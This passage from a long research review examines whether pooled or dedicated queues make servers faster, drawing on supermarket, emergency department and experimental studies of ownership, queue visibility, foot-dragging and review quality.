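A slowdown of 10.7% almost exactly cancels the benefit of sharing a line, while a slowdown of 6.86% leaves about half the saving in waiting time. Both percentages are approximations from a regression on logarithms. The exact increases are 11.3% and 7.1%, which would make the mean waits about 4.3 and 3.0 units.

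Using the larger estimate, Wang and Zhou calculate that sharing a line between two tills shortens the average time in the system only if the cashiers would be busy between about 12% and 77% of the time with separate lines. Above that range, the slowdown pushes the cashiers too close to full capacity. Below it, hardly anyone waits in either arrangement, so the slower service adds more time than sharing the line saves.

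The smaller estimate may not apply to an organisation that merges all its queues. The estimate depends on the shared lines having been longer, which happened because shoppers could choose them over the separate ones. If everybody had to use the shared line and the servers kept their old speed, an average of 2.8 people would be waiting in it, compared with 3.2 in each separate line, so the pressure to hurry would be slightly weaker at first. If the servers then slowed down, the line would grow and the pressure to speed up would return, provided that they could see the line.

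## The view that doctors work faster when waiting patients are already theirs

An emergency doctor has much more control over the flow of her work than a supermarket cashier, who can scan faster or slower but can do little about how customers reach her till. The doctor decides which tests a patient needs, can ring the laboratory about a late result, and looks after several patients at once, so how soon the next bed comes free depends partly on her. On the ownership view, she will use this control to speed things up if the people in the waiting room are already her patients.

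The main evidence is the California study by Song and colleagues.

### What changed in August 2008

The department belongs to a 162-bed Kaiser Permanente hospital in South Sacramento. The department itself had 41 beds and two to five doctors on duty, depending on the hour. Visits grew from about 65,000 in 2007 to 76,000 in 2010. The managers wanted doctors to take responsibility for patient flow before the extra patients arrived.

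From August 2008 the nurse assigned each patient to a doctor at triage, and each doctor's computer screen listed the people in the waiting room as well as those in beds. Each doctor also got two nurses and a fixed area with six beds and two hallway trolleys. Because every waiting patient now had a named doctor, no doctor could leave waiting patients for the next shift.

The hospital still paid doctors a flat rate per shift, and the nurse still assigned patients by round robin. She kept to the rotation even when one doctor had patients waiting and another had an empty bed with nobody to put in it, which is the kind of waste pooling is meant to prevent. One doctor called the new system the hardest thing the department had ever done, because "sometimes there were patients in the waiting room when there was an open bed".

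### The comparison with the rapid-care area

Patients with minor complaints went to a separate rapid-care area, which usually had one doctor and closed overnight. Its way of assigning patients never changed. Song and colleagues therefore compared the change in the main department with the change in rapid care over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that sped up or slowed down both areas by the same proportion. The analysis covered 231,081 patients between March 2007 and July 2010, and adjusted for severity, age, time of day, crowding and the individual doctor.

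In the journal version, Song and colleagues report that length of stay fell by 17% relative to rapid care, or 39 minutes for an average patient of medium severity, and that the wait fell by 9%, or four minutes. In the December 2013 working paper, they reported that length of stay fell by only 10%, or 32 minutes.

The two versions probably measure different stretches of time. If 39 minutes is 17% of a stay, the stay lasted about 230 minutes, but if 32 minutes is 10%, it lasted about 320. The working paper also reports a 17% fall, but in the time from when a doctor started on a patient to discharge or the request for a hospital bed. In the journal version, "length of stay" may mean something close to that. If so, the results agree, and 10% is the better figure for the whole visit.

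The working paper's estimates also show what happened in each area. They are approximations from a regression on logarithms.

| Change after August 2008, adjusted | Rapid care | Main department | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a doctor | −17.4% | −25.9% | −8.5% |
| Time from doctor's start to discharge or bed request | +8.7% | −8.7% | −17.4% |
| Whole stay | −2.5% | −12.5% | −10.0% |

Half of the 17.4% improvement in treatment time comes from rapid care getting slower. The full figure is right only if the main department would also have slowed by 8.7% without the reorganisation. Song and colleagues suggest that the reorganisation may instead have drawn managers' attention away from rapid care. In that case the new system caused the slowdown, and counting it as part of the improvement exaggerates the benefit. This problem affects the estimate for the whole stay less, because the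 length of stay in rapid care hardly changed.

Waits also fell by 17.4% in rapid care, where the way patients got a doctor hadn't changed, so something else was shortening waits too. One possible cause is a drop in boarding time, which is how long admitted patients stay in the emergency department until a hospital bed is ready. It averaged 301 minutes before the change and 152 after. Since about one patient in ten was admitted, this freed about 16 minutes of emergency department bed time per visit. Nearly all of that was presumably in the main department, where the sicker patients were, so comparing it with rapid care would not remove the effect. Shorter boarding could explain why patients got a bed sooner, but not why doctors finished with them sooner.

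The overall result is fairly stable across different analyses. The average stay fell by 7% after adjusting only for severity, by 12% in a simple before-and-after comparison of the main department, and by 14% when boarding was counted as part of the stay. The fall was still at least 7% when the comparison covered as little as three months either side of the change. However, all of these estimates come from one change in one department with 40 doctors.

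### Did doctors skimp?

Doctors could have shortened visits by doing less for each patient. Song and colleagues checked test records and found no significant change, relative to rapid care, in the chance that a patient had an X-ray or a laboratory test. The laboratory result is harder to interpret because in November 2008 the hospital's network began requiring a test for patients with signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Song and colleagues again found no difference when they compared the three months before and after the reorganisation, a period that mostly avoids that change.

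Admissions did not rise significantly, as they might have if doctors were clearing beds by sending doubtful cases up to a ward. Doctors' shifts in the main department did not grow longer relative to those in rapid care, so they were not finishing the extra work in their own time.

The odds of a patient dying in the main department roughly halved after the change (p ≈ 0.03). This is weak evidence that the new queue reduced deaths, because rapid care had too few deaths to serve as a comparison, so the estimate only compares a rare event before and after the change. The share of patients who came back barely changed, from 2.92% to 2.85% within 48 hours and from 6.56% to 6.53% within seven days. The return figures are unadjusted and cover the whole department, because privacy rules kept the researchers from linking one patient's visits.

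These checks make gross neglect unlikely, but they are much less informative about small lapses. The test records show only whether a patient had at least one test, so they would not show that a doctor had ordered two tests instead of four. The data also don't show whether a diagnosis was right.

### What doctors did differently

The ownership explanation comes from interviews and from watching the staff. Song told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that doctors with their own queues began to chase test results by phone instead of waiting for the laboratory to send them, because they wanted to free their beds for patients in the waiting room. In her account, it matters that doctors can see how many patients are waiting and know that those patients are theirs.

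The doctor who had felt no responsibility for filling an empty bed also told the researchers that he often used to have idle time. He did little to speed things up because, although he could have seen more patients, he had no way of getting them out of the waiting room. More effort would have freed a bed, but the next patient to fill it would usually have gone to a colleague, so he was not describing someone who avoids work.

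*When several lines are better than one* (Song, Roels and Armony, 2020), a reprint of their INSEAD article, limits the argument to work in which people decide for themselves how long a job needs. It still recommends pooling for routine tasks. The Shanghai cashiers don't fit that division, because they slowed down in shared lines even though their work was routine, but cashiers may slow down for other reasons.

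Interviews are a weak way to establish a cause. One of the researchers spent 86 hours shadowing staff in the summer of 2012, four years after the change, so any comparison the staff made with the old system came from memory. The researchers also changed their explanation more than once. They switched from loafing to ownership between the working paper and the journal version. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, March 2013), credited both less loafing and a fairer use of shared nurses and equipment. All three versions use data from the same department and the same years.

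### The old system was not a textbook pooled queue

Before the change, patients in California had one shared line for beds, followed by a separate line for each doctor. Once patients reached a bed, a round-robin system assigned each of them to the next doctor in the rotation. If that doctor was busy, the patient waited, even if another doctor was free.

The journal version describes both systems as having a "fairness constraint", meaning the round robin. The department therefore lost little pooling when it switched to separate queues, and a modest improvement in doctors' speed was enough to outweigh that loss. The study is good evidence that assigning patients earlier helped, but it cannot show that separate queues would beat a shared line from which any free doctor takes the next patient, because the department never tried such a line.

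### Does round robin rule out loafing?

Wang and Zhou argue that it does, because working slowly did not reduce a doctor's share of the patients.

That is right about a doctor's share of new patients, but she could still reduce the total being shared. Doctors received no new patients in the last two hours of a shift, and anyone still in the waiting room then went to another doctor. Suppose four doctors are taking turns, and twelve beds would normally come free shortly before one doctor's cut-off. Each of the four would get three new patients. If she keeps four of her patients in their beds until after the cut-off, only eight beds come free, and each doctor gets two. Her share is still a quarter, but she gets one patient fewer, and four people are left in the waiting room.

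So a doctor could loaf before the change, but with little reward, since she had to delay four discharges to avoid one new patient. After the change, loafing was pointless because the nurse had already put the waiting patients on the doctor's list.

Song and colleagues tested for this in the December working paper by measuring how quickly doctors discharged patients near the end of a shift. If doctors had been stalling before the cut-off, the new system should have raised the discharge rate most in the two hours just before it. The rate rose by 0.12 patients an hour in the final two hours of the shift, and by a further 0.05 in the two hours before those (p < 0.03). The researchers read the further rise as a sign of less loafing.

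The effect is very small. Doctors discharged about 2.4 patients an hour on average, so 0.05 is about 2%, or one extra patient in that two-hour window every ten shifts. We would also expect this effect from ownership, since a doctor who can see her own patients waiting has a reason to clear beds before the end of the day. Patterns late in a shift are hard to interpret anyway. Joseph, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *Emergency physicians' active patient queues over the course of a shift* that doctors who choose their own patients take on fewer as the shift goes on, but their load may not get lighter, because assessing one patient often takes many hours.

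The end-of-shift evidence is consistent with some loafing, but a reduction in that loafing cannot explain most of a 10% fall in length of stay. Wang and Zhou seem right that ownership is the more plausible explanation, though they overstate their argument. The two explanations also overlap, because taking away the option of leaving patients to the next shift removes a reason to loaf and is also part of what made the patients a particular doctor's own.

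### A model of servers who care about their customers

Armony and colleagues modeled what would happen if servers felt ownership of their customers. Each server chooses her capacity, or how fast she can work, and nobody earns more by working faster. The model represents ownership as two penalties, one for the time her customers spend in service and one for the time they wait. The size of the penalties represents how much she cares, and the balance between them represents how far her concern extends to customers who are still waiting. Her best speed depends on the speeds her colleagues choose, so the model is a game, and its solution is a set of speeds that no server would want to change on her own.

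In this game, pooling loses most of its advantage. If servers have the same kind of concern for customers under both arrangements, the average total time is almost the same with shared and separate queues. But separate queues can be much faster if servers care so little that they choose to be busy nearly all the time, and also care far more about customers' time in service than their time waiting.

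A simplified version with two servers shows why. When a server with her own line speeds up, she spends less time on each customer and serves the same number. In a shared line she also picks up customers whom her colleague would have served, so her busy time falls by less. The reduction is 1/(1 + u) times what it would be with her own line, where u is utilisation. Sharing therefore takes away a third of this reward for speed when servers are busy half the time, and nearly half of it when they are busy almost all the time.

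Concern for waiting customers has a different effect. Two servers who share a line need only about half as much spare capacity to keep customers' total time the same, and they choose to provide roughly that much if each feels responsible for half the line. Pooling then makes the servers' work easier but leaves customers' total time about the same.

The table shows the results for one new request per server every ten minutes. The two weights measure how much a server minds having a customer in service and having one in line, relative to the effort of working fast enough to handle one more request every ten minutes. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from Armony and colleagues.

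| Weight on customers in service | Weight on customers waiting | Time busy, separate and shared | Mean total time, separate lines | Mean total time, shared line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% and 66% | 10 min | 11.6 min |
| 0 | 0.01 | 91% and 95% | 100 min | 103 min |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 94% and 98% | 146 min | 240 min |

Separate queues do much better than a shared queue only in the last row, where the servers are very busy and hardly think about the line.

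The California doctors do not obviously fit that case. At least one of them remembered having idle time, and round robin prevented a faster doctor from picking up a colleague's patients. Another of Armony and colleagues' results fits them better. Separate queues help more if switching to them makes servers care about more of the people waiting, as when a doctor who used to think only of the patients in beds starts to think of those in the waiting room too. The model shows the effects of such a change but assumes that it happens. Song, Armony and Roels (2024) later examined ownership directly in online experiments.

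### Early assignment or a doctor's own beds

Doctors in California got their own beds and nurses when they got their own waiting patients, and the beds alone might have made them faster. Under the old system, a doctor who hurried to free a bed usually freed it for a colleague's patient. With four doctors on duty, the bed went to her own next patient only one time in four. Once she had her own beds, every discharge made room for her next patient. Even a doctor who wanted only a steady flow of work, and didn't care about the patients waiting, would then have a reason to work faster.

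The March 2013 draft separately attributed a 9.9% fall in length of stay to giving doctors their own patients and a 7.8% fall to giving them their own nurses and equipment. But the 9.9% is the difference between the main department and rapid care. Beds and nurses also changed only in the main department, so that figure already includes their effect.

The 7.8% comes from a test of whether a fast colleague on the same shift slowed everyone else down by tying up shared nurses and machines, and whether this stopped after the change. The test is clever, but about 86% of patients came in when a fast colleague was on duty, so the result depends on how unusual the remaining shifts were. The two percentages describe overlapping effects of one reorganisation, so adding them would count some of the effect twice.

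A better test would give doctors their patients on arrival without also giving the doctors beds. *Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Stewart and colleagues, 2015) describes a change that came close to this at the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Arizona in June 2012. Until then, the nurse in charge put all charts in a single rack, and doctors picked them up when they chose. After the change, a computer assigned each patient to a doctor 60 seconds after registration. A doctor starting a shift got three patients in a row and then took turns with the others, with no new patients in the last 90 minutes and at most 16 in a nine-hour shift. Each doctor had a separate rack and had to see every patient whose chart was in it. The doctors were salaried before and after the change.

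Traub and colleagues compared 23,514 visits in the last year of the old system with 24,112 in the first year of the new one.

| | Doctors choose from one rack | Computer assigns on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of stay | 232 min | 207 min |
| Median time from arrival to doctor | 39 min | 22 min |
| Left before seeing a doctor | 0.73% | 0.36% |
| Complaints per 1,000 visits | 9.0 | 5.4 |

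After adjustment for patient mix, staffing and how full the hospital was, length of stay fell by 8% (95% interval about 6% to 10%). It fell by 11% for patients who went home, but the change for admitted patients was not significant. The average stay became shorter for every doctor who worked through both years. The share of patients returning within 72 hours did not change significantly after adjustment. This is mildly reassuring about quality, though Traub and colleagues warn that researchers dispute how well early returns measure it.

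The 8% fall is close to the working paper's 10%, even though the Mayo doctors did not get their own beds. Early assignment can therefore help without dedicated beds, although the doctors disliked being responsible for people in the waiting room when they had no room or nurse for them. Early assignment also gave nurses a doctor to call from the start, and let doctors order tests or examine a patient in a triage room before a bed came free.

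The time savings came at different stages, however. In California most of the improvement was in treatment, while at Mayo about two-thirds of it was in the wait for a doctor (11 of 18 minutes in the adjusted averages). Part of the Mayo reduction may be an artefact, since doctors may have started to claim patients on the electronic board before seeing them, to show they had taken responsibility. But under the old Mayo system, a doctor could also leave a chart in the rack and hope that someone else would take it, which round robin had prevented in California. Traub and colleagues think the new system worked largely because it settled who should pick up the next patient. A rule that sent each new patient to whichever doctor was free might have done that equally well without giving each doctor a separate queue.

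The Mayo study also had no comparison group, and conditions improved in the second year. There were slightly more doctors and nurses for each patient, the hospital was 83% full instead of 92%, and the number of days on which admitted patients were held in the department fell from 31 to 6. The analysis adjusts for these changes but may not remove all of their effect.

Older studies found similar results but don't establish the cause. Traub and colleagues summarise three hospitals that assigned patients to alternating teams. Two reported that patients saw a doctor 9.5 and 13 minutes sooner, and none reported a change in length of stay. A teaching hospital introduced rotation for trainee doctors on the medical side of its emergency department, and stays there became about 15% shorter. Stays became longer on the surgical side, which kept its old system.

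## The view that visibility and assignment rules matter more than sharing

Song, Tucker and Murrell (2015) studied California doctors who became responsible for waiting patients, got a list of them and could no longer leave them to a colleague. These changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one made the doctors faster.

The ownership view is that the doctors worked faster mainly because they felt the waiting patients were theirs. A rival view is that speed depends mainly on what servers can see and who assigns the work. If the rival view is right, a team could keep its shared queue and work just as fast, as long as everyone knew how much was waiting and nobody could avoid the next request.

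### Knowing how much work is waiting

Hummy Song, who led the California study, later worked with Mor Armony and Guillaume Roels on two online experiments in which people handled simulated healthcare tasks. They compared pooled with dedicated queues and measured two possible causes of any difference: ownership of customers, and how accurately people knew their load (queue-length awareness). People worked faster with dedicated queues, and their work was no worse in quality.

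People with a dedicated queue worked faster partly because they were less likely to underestimate how long their queue was. Awareness of queue length was therefore a mediator, an intermediate step through which the dedicated queue affected speed.

Ownership had the opposite effect. People with dedicated queues felt more ownership of the customers still waiting, but this feeling slowed them down, apparently because it distracted them from the customer they were serving. This is suppression, in which one effect of a change works against the overall result and hides part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a dedicated queue saves 6 seconds per customer through better awareness and 7 through other causes, but the feeling of ownership adds 3. The total saving is then 10 seconds, when it would have been 13 without that feeling.

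This fits poorly with the ownership explanation and with the model by Armony, Roels and Song (2021), in which servers who care about waiting customers have a reason to speed up. In California, the doctors' new list of waiting patients may have mattered more than their responsibility for those patients.

The experiments do not rule out an effect of ownership in a hospital, however. A doctor who worries about the waiting room can ring the laboratory or ask a nurse to prepare a patient for discharge. Someone doing an online task probably has fewer ways to act on that concern to work faster, so the concern may just distract them. Song and colleagues also changed only the type of queue, and measured awareness and ownership without manipulating them. People who concentrate well may both work faster and keep a better count, in which case some of the effect attributed to awareness would be due to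 concentration.

They also looked at what happened when people moved from a dedicated queue to a pooled one. The faster pace and better awareness lasted, but the stronger feeling of ownership did not, so that feeling probably wasn't what kept people fast. Habit could also explain why they stayed fast.

If this carry-over also happens at work, it complicates before-and-after studies. A company that merges its queues might see no slowdown at first because existing staff keep their old pace, while new staff who have only known the shared queue might work more slowly. Having people work from their own queues for a while might also be an inexpensive way to teach them to keep track of a shared one, but an online experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months.

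### Two doctors who divide the work themselves

The evidence on assignment rules is stronger. Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, studied a large academic emergency department where the same doctors worked under two systems. Chan's 2014 draft covers 380,699 visits over six years.

The department had two treatment areas, Alpha and Bravo, usually with two doctors in each. In Alpha, a triage nurse sent patients to the area and the two doctors decided between themselves who would take each one. In Bravo, each doctor had his own beds, so by choosing a bed the nurse also chose the doctor. In March 2010 the department let Bravo's two doctors share their beds, which gave Bravo the same system as Alpha. The managers wanted more flexibility because Bravo was getting busier, and they did not consider this a major reform. Doctors still earned a salary plus a 10% productivity bonus.

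Chan measured the time from a patient's arrival in the treatment area to the doctor's discharge order, which leaves out the wait at triage and any wait for a hospital bed. After the change, this time fell by 11% to 15% in Bravo relative to Alpha, or about 20 to 25 minutes per patient. That is roughly the difference between an average doctor and one who is a standard deviation faster. Doctors saved this time while ordering about the same tests and treatments as before. In May 2011 the department put both areas under nurse assignment, found that this made them much less efficient, and reversed the decision the following January.

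Chan's explanation is foot-dragging, which could work because the nurse judged who had room mainly by how many patients each doctor had. In his model, a doctor who is ready to discharge a patient delays by

K(π − ½)/(2Δ),

where K is how much the doctor minds getting a new patient, π is the chance that the nurse sends the next patient to the doctor with the shorter list, and Δ is the period within which that patient is due to arrive. If the nurse ignores the lists and tosses a coin, π is ½ and the delay is zero.

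A nurse who knows that doctors stall has reason to pay less attention to their lists, but then she will sometimes send a patient to a doctor who really is overloaded. Two doctors in the same room can judge each other's workload better than she can, because each sees whether the other looks busy and whether staff keep going in and out of his patients' rooms. A long list is therefore less likely to convince one doctor that the other is overloaded.

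### A test based on patients who may never come

The formula may also help detect foot-dragging. When more patients are on their way, Δ is smaller, so a doctor who wants to avoid them should stall for longer, even if those patients end up in the other treatment area.

Chan measured expected future work by the number of people who had arrived at triage in the past hour and, separately, by the number in the waiting room. Doctors could see these patients on a computer but did not know where the nurse would send them. The number arriving at the department was only weakly correlated with the number reaching a particular area (at most 0.21), so Chan could separate the work that doctors expected from the work they got.

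When the nurse assigned patients, each additional person arriving or waiting was associated with a stay about 0.6% longer. When the two doctors divided the patients themselves, the number arriving or waiting made no difference to length of stay. The two systems were about equally fast when few patients were coming, and the gap widened as the department filled up. After Chan accounted for how doctors responded to the number of patients arriving or waiting, the remaining difference between the systems was small and not statistically significant. Foot-dragging can therefore explain essentially all of the 11% to 15% difference.

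Other explanations fit this pattern less well. A general shortage of nurses or scanners on busy days should have slowed care under both systems. Doctors who cared about the people in the waiting room should have worked faster as it filled, not slower. Chan also checked whether doctors who shared patients were waiting for each other to take the next one. If so, patients should have waited longer for a doctor's first order, but they did not.

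### A colleague in the same room

For two or three hours around changes of shift, a doctor was often alone in a treatment area while other doctors worked elsewhere in the department. Chan used these periods to test whether being seen by a colleague reduced foot-dragging.

| Who assigns patients, and who is present | Effect of more patients arriving at the department |
|---|---|
| Nurse assigns, colleague in the same area | Stays get longer |
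| Nurse assigns, no colleague in the area | Stays lengthen about five times as much |
| Doctors divide patients, colleague in the same area | No effect |
| Officially shared area, but only one doctor in it | Stays lengthen almost three times as much as in the first row |
| Only one doctor in the whole department | No effect |

The last two rows are the most persuasive. A doctor alone in a shared area has nobody to divide patients with, so the nurse in effect assigns them to him, and he stalls. He doesn't stall when he is the only doctor in the department and every patient will come to him anyway. If doctors were slower just because they were working alone on a busy day, they should have been slower in the second case too.

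Having a colleague present made doctors stall less, even when the nurse alone assigned the patients. Doctors therefore seem to care whether a peer can see them stalling. Giving the two doctors control over assignment eliminated the remaining stalling.

Foot-dragging took a few months to disappear from Bravo after the change. At first, new patients were more likely to go to the doctor with the longer list. Chan suggests that doctors could see when a colleague was stalling and left the next patient for him. After about three months, patients were again more likely to go to the doctor with the shorter list, and more consistently than when the nurse assigned them.

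### Why sharing made these doctors faster

Chan's result is a clear exception to any general rule that sharing a queue weakens effort. Patients in the waiting room had no named doctor under either system. Doctors in Bravo became faster after the change, even though they shared more than before. They were now jointly responsible for each patient who reached the area until one of them took the case.

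The Mayo Clinic's department in Arizona did the reverse when it replaced its shared rack of charts with assignment by computer, and stays became shorter there too. Each change removed a way of leaving the next patient to someone else. It therefore seems more useful to ask what a server gains by being slow than whether the queue is shared.

Loafing might still return in a larger shared pool unless managers split it into small groups. Bravo's doctors worked in pairs and could see each other, and nobody can watch nine colleagues as closely as one. The old system was also easy to exploit because the nurse had discretion and poor information. Under a strict round robin, there would have been little foot-dragging to remove, and sharing might have helped much less.

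### When partners can see the queue

The doctors in Chan's study worked together repeatedly, which gave them a reason to care about their reputations. Rosokha and Wei's two experiments show why a visible queue can weaken such an incentive. In the first, 280 students worked in pairs, with two, three or four customers in the queue in each round. Each student chose high or low effort. After every round, the chance of playing another with the same partner was 50%, 67% or 83%, so a pairing lasted two, three or six rounds on average.

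With four customers in the queue, each student earned 48 points if both worked hard and 25 if neither did. If only one worked hard, that student earned 12 and the other earned 50. With only two customers, low effort was enough to serve both customers, and the students earned more by not working hard.

Suppose that each student works hard until the other slacks, and then slacks for good. For this threat to keep both working hard at every queue length, the chance of another round must be at least 72% if they can see the queue, but 58% is enough if they can't. When the queue is visible, the threat has to outweigh the temptation to slack in every round, including rounds when hard work achieves nothing. When it is hidden, the threat only has to outweigh the average temptation. But students who can see the queue need only a 19% chance of another round to both work hard when it is full.

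A second experiment, with 142 students, described the task more explicitly as a queue and used different payments. The table shows how often students chose high effort in the second half of each experiment, once they had some practice.

| Chance of another round | Queue visible | Queue hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 50% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| First experiment, 67% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| First experiment, 83% | 28.4% | 36.8% |
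| Second experiment, 50% | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Second experiment, 83% | 38.5% | 62.4% |

In long pairings, hiding the queue raised effort by a statistically significant amount only in the second experiment. Some of that extra effort was useless because low effort would have been enough to serve two customers, but with two in the queue, students chose high effort 76% of the time when it was hidden and 9% when it was visible. The extra effort was useful mostly with three customers, when students chose high effort 74% of the time with the queue hidden and 55% with it visible. Hiding the queue shortened customers' average wait by about 17% in the second experiment and made practically no difference in the first.

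These results make it hard to recommend visibility as a general cure for slow work. Visibility helped in brief sessions here and in the study by Shunko and colleagues, whose participants slowed down when they couldn't see the customers, but a permanent team may respond differently. In Rosokha and Wei's experiments and Chan's hospital, people also had some idea of what their partner was doing, and this may matter more than seeing the queue. But Rosokha and Wei's students were choosing between two buttons, so the experiments measure willingness to cooperate, not how tiring or absorbing real work is.

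### Doctors who claim too many patients

When people choose their own work from a shared queue, they can also take too much of it. In *One at a Time?*, Hathaway, Kagan and Jones (2026) analysed 1.4 million visits between 2013 and 2022 to five American emergency departments where doctors claimed patients from an electronic board. Hathaway and colleagues counted patients as a batch if a doctor claimed them within five minutes of one another, too little time to examine one before claiming the next.

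When at least two patients were available, the typical doctor batched about 29% of the time, but individual rates ranged from 4% to 65%. Doctors batched most when they had few patients of their own and many patients were unclaimed. A doctor with one patient on her list and at least four unclaimed on the board batched about half the time.

A batch turns part of the shared queue into a private one. If a doctor claims two patients, the second must wait for her even if a colleague is free. Hathaway and colleagues estimate that patients who waited behind another in a batch stayed about 9% to 12% longer than similar patients the same doctor claimed one at a time. Stays were also longer in larger batches. The analysis adjusts for how busy the department and the doctor were, but cannot show whether batching slowed the department as a whole.

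These doctors took on more patients than they could start treating, whereas the doctors in Chan's study tried to avoid new ones, so avoiding work does not explain the slowdown here. Chan's model allows for both behaviors, because K becomes negative when a doctor welcomes new patients, and that doctor will then want to look less busy than he is. Pay might explain the difference, since the doctors in the five departments were paid partly by the case.

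Hathaway and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 203 healthcare workers. Each ran a simulated emergency department with a computerised partner that always took one patient at a time. Participants had to commit to taking either one patient or two whenever they could. For one group, the bonus depended on how many patients they treated themselves, which made taking two the better choice by about 15%. For another, it depended on the pair's total, which made taking one better by about the same amount. In both groups, 94% chose to take two.

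Adding one sentence pointing out that the partner could be left idle reduced this to 77%. Among 73 practising emergency doctors paid according to the pair's total, 73% chose to take two without the sentence and 56% did with it. That drop is about the same size, but the sample was small and the result is only marginally significant (p = 0.065).

Many participants said they wanted to avoid being idle, or thought taking two patients would get more people treated. The second belief is wrong in this simulation, and that mistake may explain why a warning about the partner worked better than changing the bonus. The experiment probably exaggerates how much people welcome extra work, because the computer carried out the chosen strategy and a second patient required no effort from the participant. The experiment still shows that a shared queue can lose some of its advantage even when everyone means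 well. Hathaway and colleagues suggest changing the board so that a doctor can claim only one patient at a time unless she gives a reason.

### A hidden queue for one worker

People who can see a shared queue learn about their colleagues as well as their own load. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, ran online experiments in which participants had no colleagues. Each had their own queue of grocery orders, which kept arriving, and had to fill all of them. In one comparison, everyone handled the orders as they came in, but 107 people could see the whole queue and got an alert when a new order arrived, while the other 100 saw only the order they were working on.

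Hiding the queue made almost no difference to speed or errors. In Kagan's other experiments, people worked about 20% faster just after a new order arrived, but he thinks they made up for these bursts by slowing down in quieter periods. A study of only the minutes after an arrival would therefore exaggerate the benefit of showing people the queue.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Song and colleagues that people worked faster when they had a better idea of their load. A wrong impression may do more harm than none. People who think only two customers are waiting when there are six may relax, while people who have no idea may keep working. Awareness of the load in the earlier experiments may also have been partly a sign that people were concentrating. Kagan's result makes it more likely that visibility matters mainly when there are colleagues to rely on or compete with, although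 a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 100.

The sequence of the work had a clearer effect than seeing the queue. When the computer made people do the easiest orders first, they made about 30% fewer errors than people who chose their own sequence or did the orders in the sequence they arrived. Average speed was about the same, so measuring only time would have shown no benefit.

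## Whether slower work is worse work

Measuring only time does little harm when the servers are cashiers, because a cashier who tries harder serves customers faster. But someone whose job is to find errors, such as a proofreader, usually has to spend longer to do it well.

Loafing makes a cashier slower but a reviewer faster, because a reviewer who loafs glances at a request and approves it. If reviewers slowed down by 10.7% in a shared queue, as the Shanghai cashiers did, they might be loafing or reading more closely. We could tell which only from a measure of quality, such as T-Mobile's repeat calls or the checks on tests and return visits in California.

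### A reviewer who decides how long to look

Suppose that one request in a hundred contains a harmful error, and that each missed error does damage worth 4,000 minutes of work. Suppose also that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a request with an error catches it with probability 1 − exp(−t/2), which is 63% for two minutes, 86% for four and 95% for six. The expected damage from approving a request unread is then worth 40 minutes of work, 20 times as much as a two-minute review takes.

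If the reviewer bears the full cost of a miss, the total he wants to minimise for each request is

t + 40 exp(−t/2).

The reviewer should keep reading until another minute costs as much as it saves, which happens when exp(−t/2) is 1/20. That gives t = 2 ln 20, or about 6 minutes, at which point he catches 95% of errors.

Now suppose he is one of five reviewers who share a queue, and nobody records who approved what. When an error gets through, he takes a fifth of the blame, so the 40 in the formula becomes 8. He stops after 2 ln 4 minutes, or about 2.8, and catches 75% of errors. Out of every 10,000 requests, 25 errors get through instead of 5.

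The queue now looks faster. If six-minute reviews kept each reviewer busy 80% of the time, the shorter reviews keep him busy 37% of the time. Even if each reviewer still had a separate queue, the mean wait would fall from about 12 minutes to less than one, assuming requests arrive at random and all reviews take the same time. But the total loss per request, counting both the reviewer's time and the missed errors, rises from the equivalent of 8 minutes' work to 12.8.

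This loss of care comes from the missing record, not from the shared queue. A reviewer who is no longer accountable for a queue can still be accountable for each case he handles. If a log names him as the approver and he bears the full consequences of a miss, it doesn't matter which queue the request came from. The formula is the same as before, so he still spends 6 minutes and catches 95%.

This result depends on his time costing him the same in both arrangements. Suppose that he answers for every miss, but each minute now costs him twice as much, perhaps because his colleagues resent the delay. He stops after 4.6 minutes and catches 90%, so twice as many errors get through as before. In general, the share of errors he misses is

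p/(20s),

where p is the price of a minute to him, compared with 1 at the start, and s is the share of a miss's cost that he bears. A log can keep s at 1, but a shared queue might still raise p.

### When each customer brings a bonus

When workers are paid for each customer served, an extra minute with one customer can cost them income. *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services*, published in *Operations Research*, models this for services whose quality rises with the time spent. The term "customer-intensive" comes from *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, an earlier model of the same trade-off between better service and shorter waits.

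The newer model has two identical servers (the "agents" of the title) and customers who join as long as the service is worth the wait. Each server chooses a speed, μ, which is the number of customers she could serve in a unit of time. Each customer gets a benefit of

V − αμ − cW,

where V is the value of the service if the server had unlimited time, α is how much speed damages quality, W is the mean wait and c is the cost of waiting. For each customer she serves, the server receives a bonus equal to that benefit, but bears a cost of e/μ for the time she spends.

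A server with her own line gets the same number of customers at any speed that keeps them joining, so she chooses the speed that gives the best result per customer, whatever V is. In a shared line, working faster also brings her customers who would have gone to her colleague, and they are worth more to her when V is high. But the wait is already shorter in a shared line, so she has less reason to hurry for the customers' sake. *Online Appendix to “Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services”* proves that sharing a line slows servers down when V is below a single threshold and speeds them up when V is above it.

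Customers gain from the shorter wait when servers speed up, so they become worse off than with separate lines only above a second, higher threshold. The servers become worse off too above a third threshold.

The table shows an example with assumed numbers. Each server gets one customer an hour on average. Half an hour of waiting lowers a customer's payoff by 1, and half an hour of work lowers a server's by 1. Rushing lowers the value of the service by 1 if the server spends half an hour on a customer and by 2 if she spends a quarter of an hour.

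| | Time with each customer | Mean wait | Customer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 3, separate lines | 20 min | 10 min | 1.17 |
| V = 3, shared line | 24 min | 4 min | 1.59 |
| V = 10, separate lines | 20 min | 10 min | 8.17 |
| V = 10, shared line | 15 min | 1 min | 7.95 |

With these numbers, servers speed up when V is above 5.0, customers are worse off when it is above 7.7, and servers are worse off too when it is above 9.3. In the last row, customers are worse off even though every measure of speed has improved: the wait has almost disappeared and servers spend less time on each customer.

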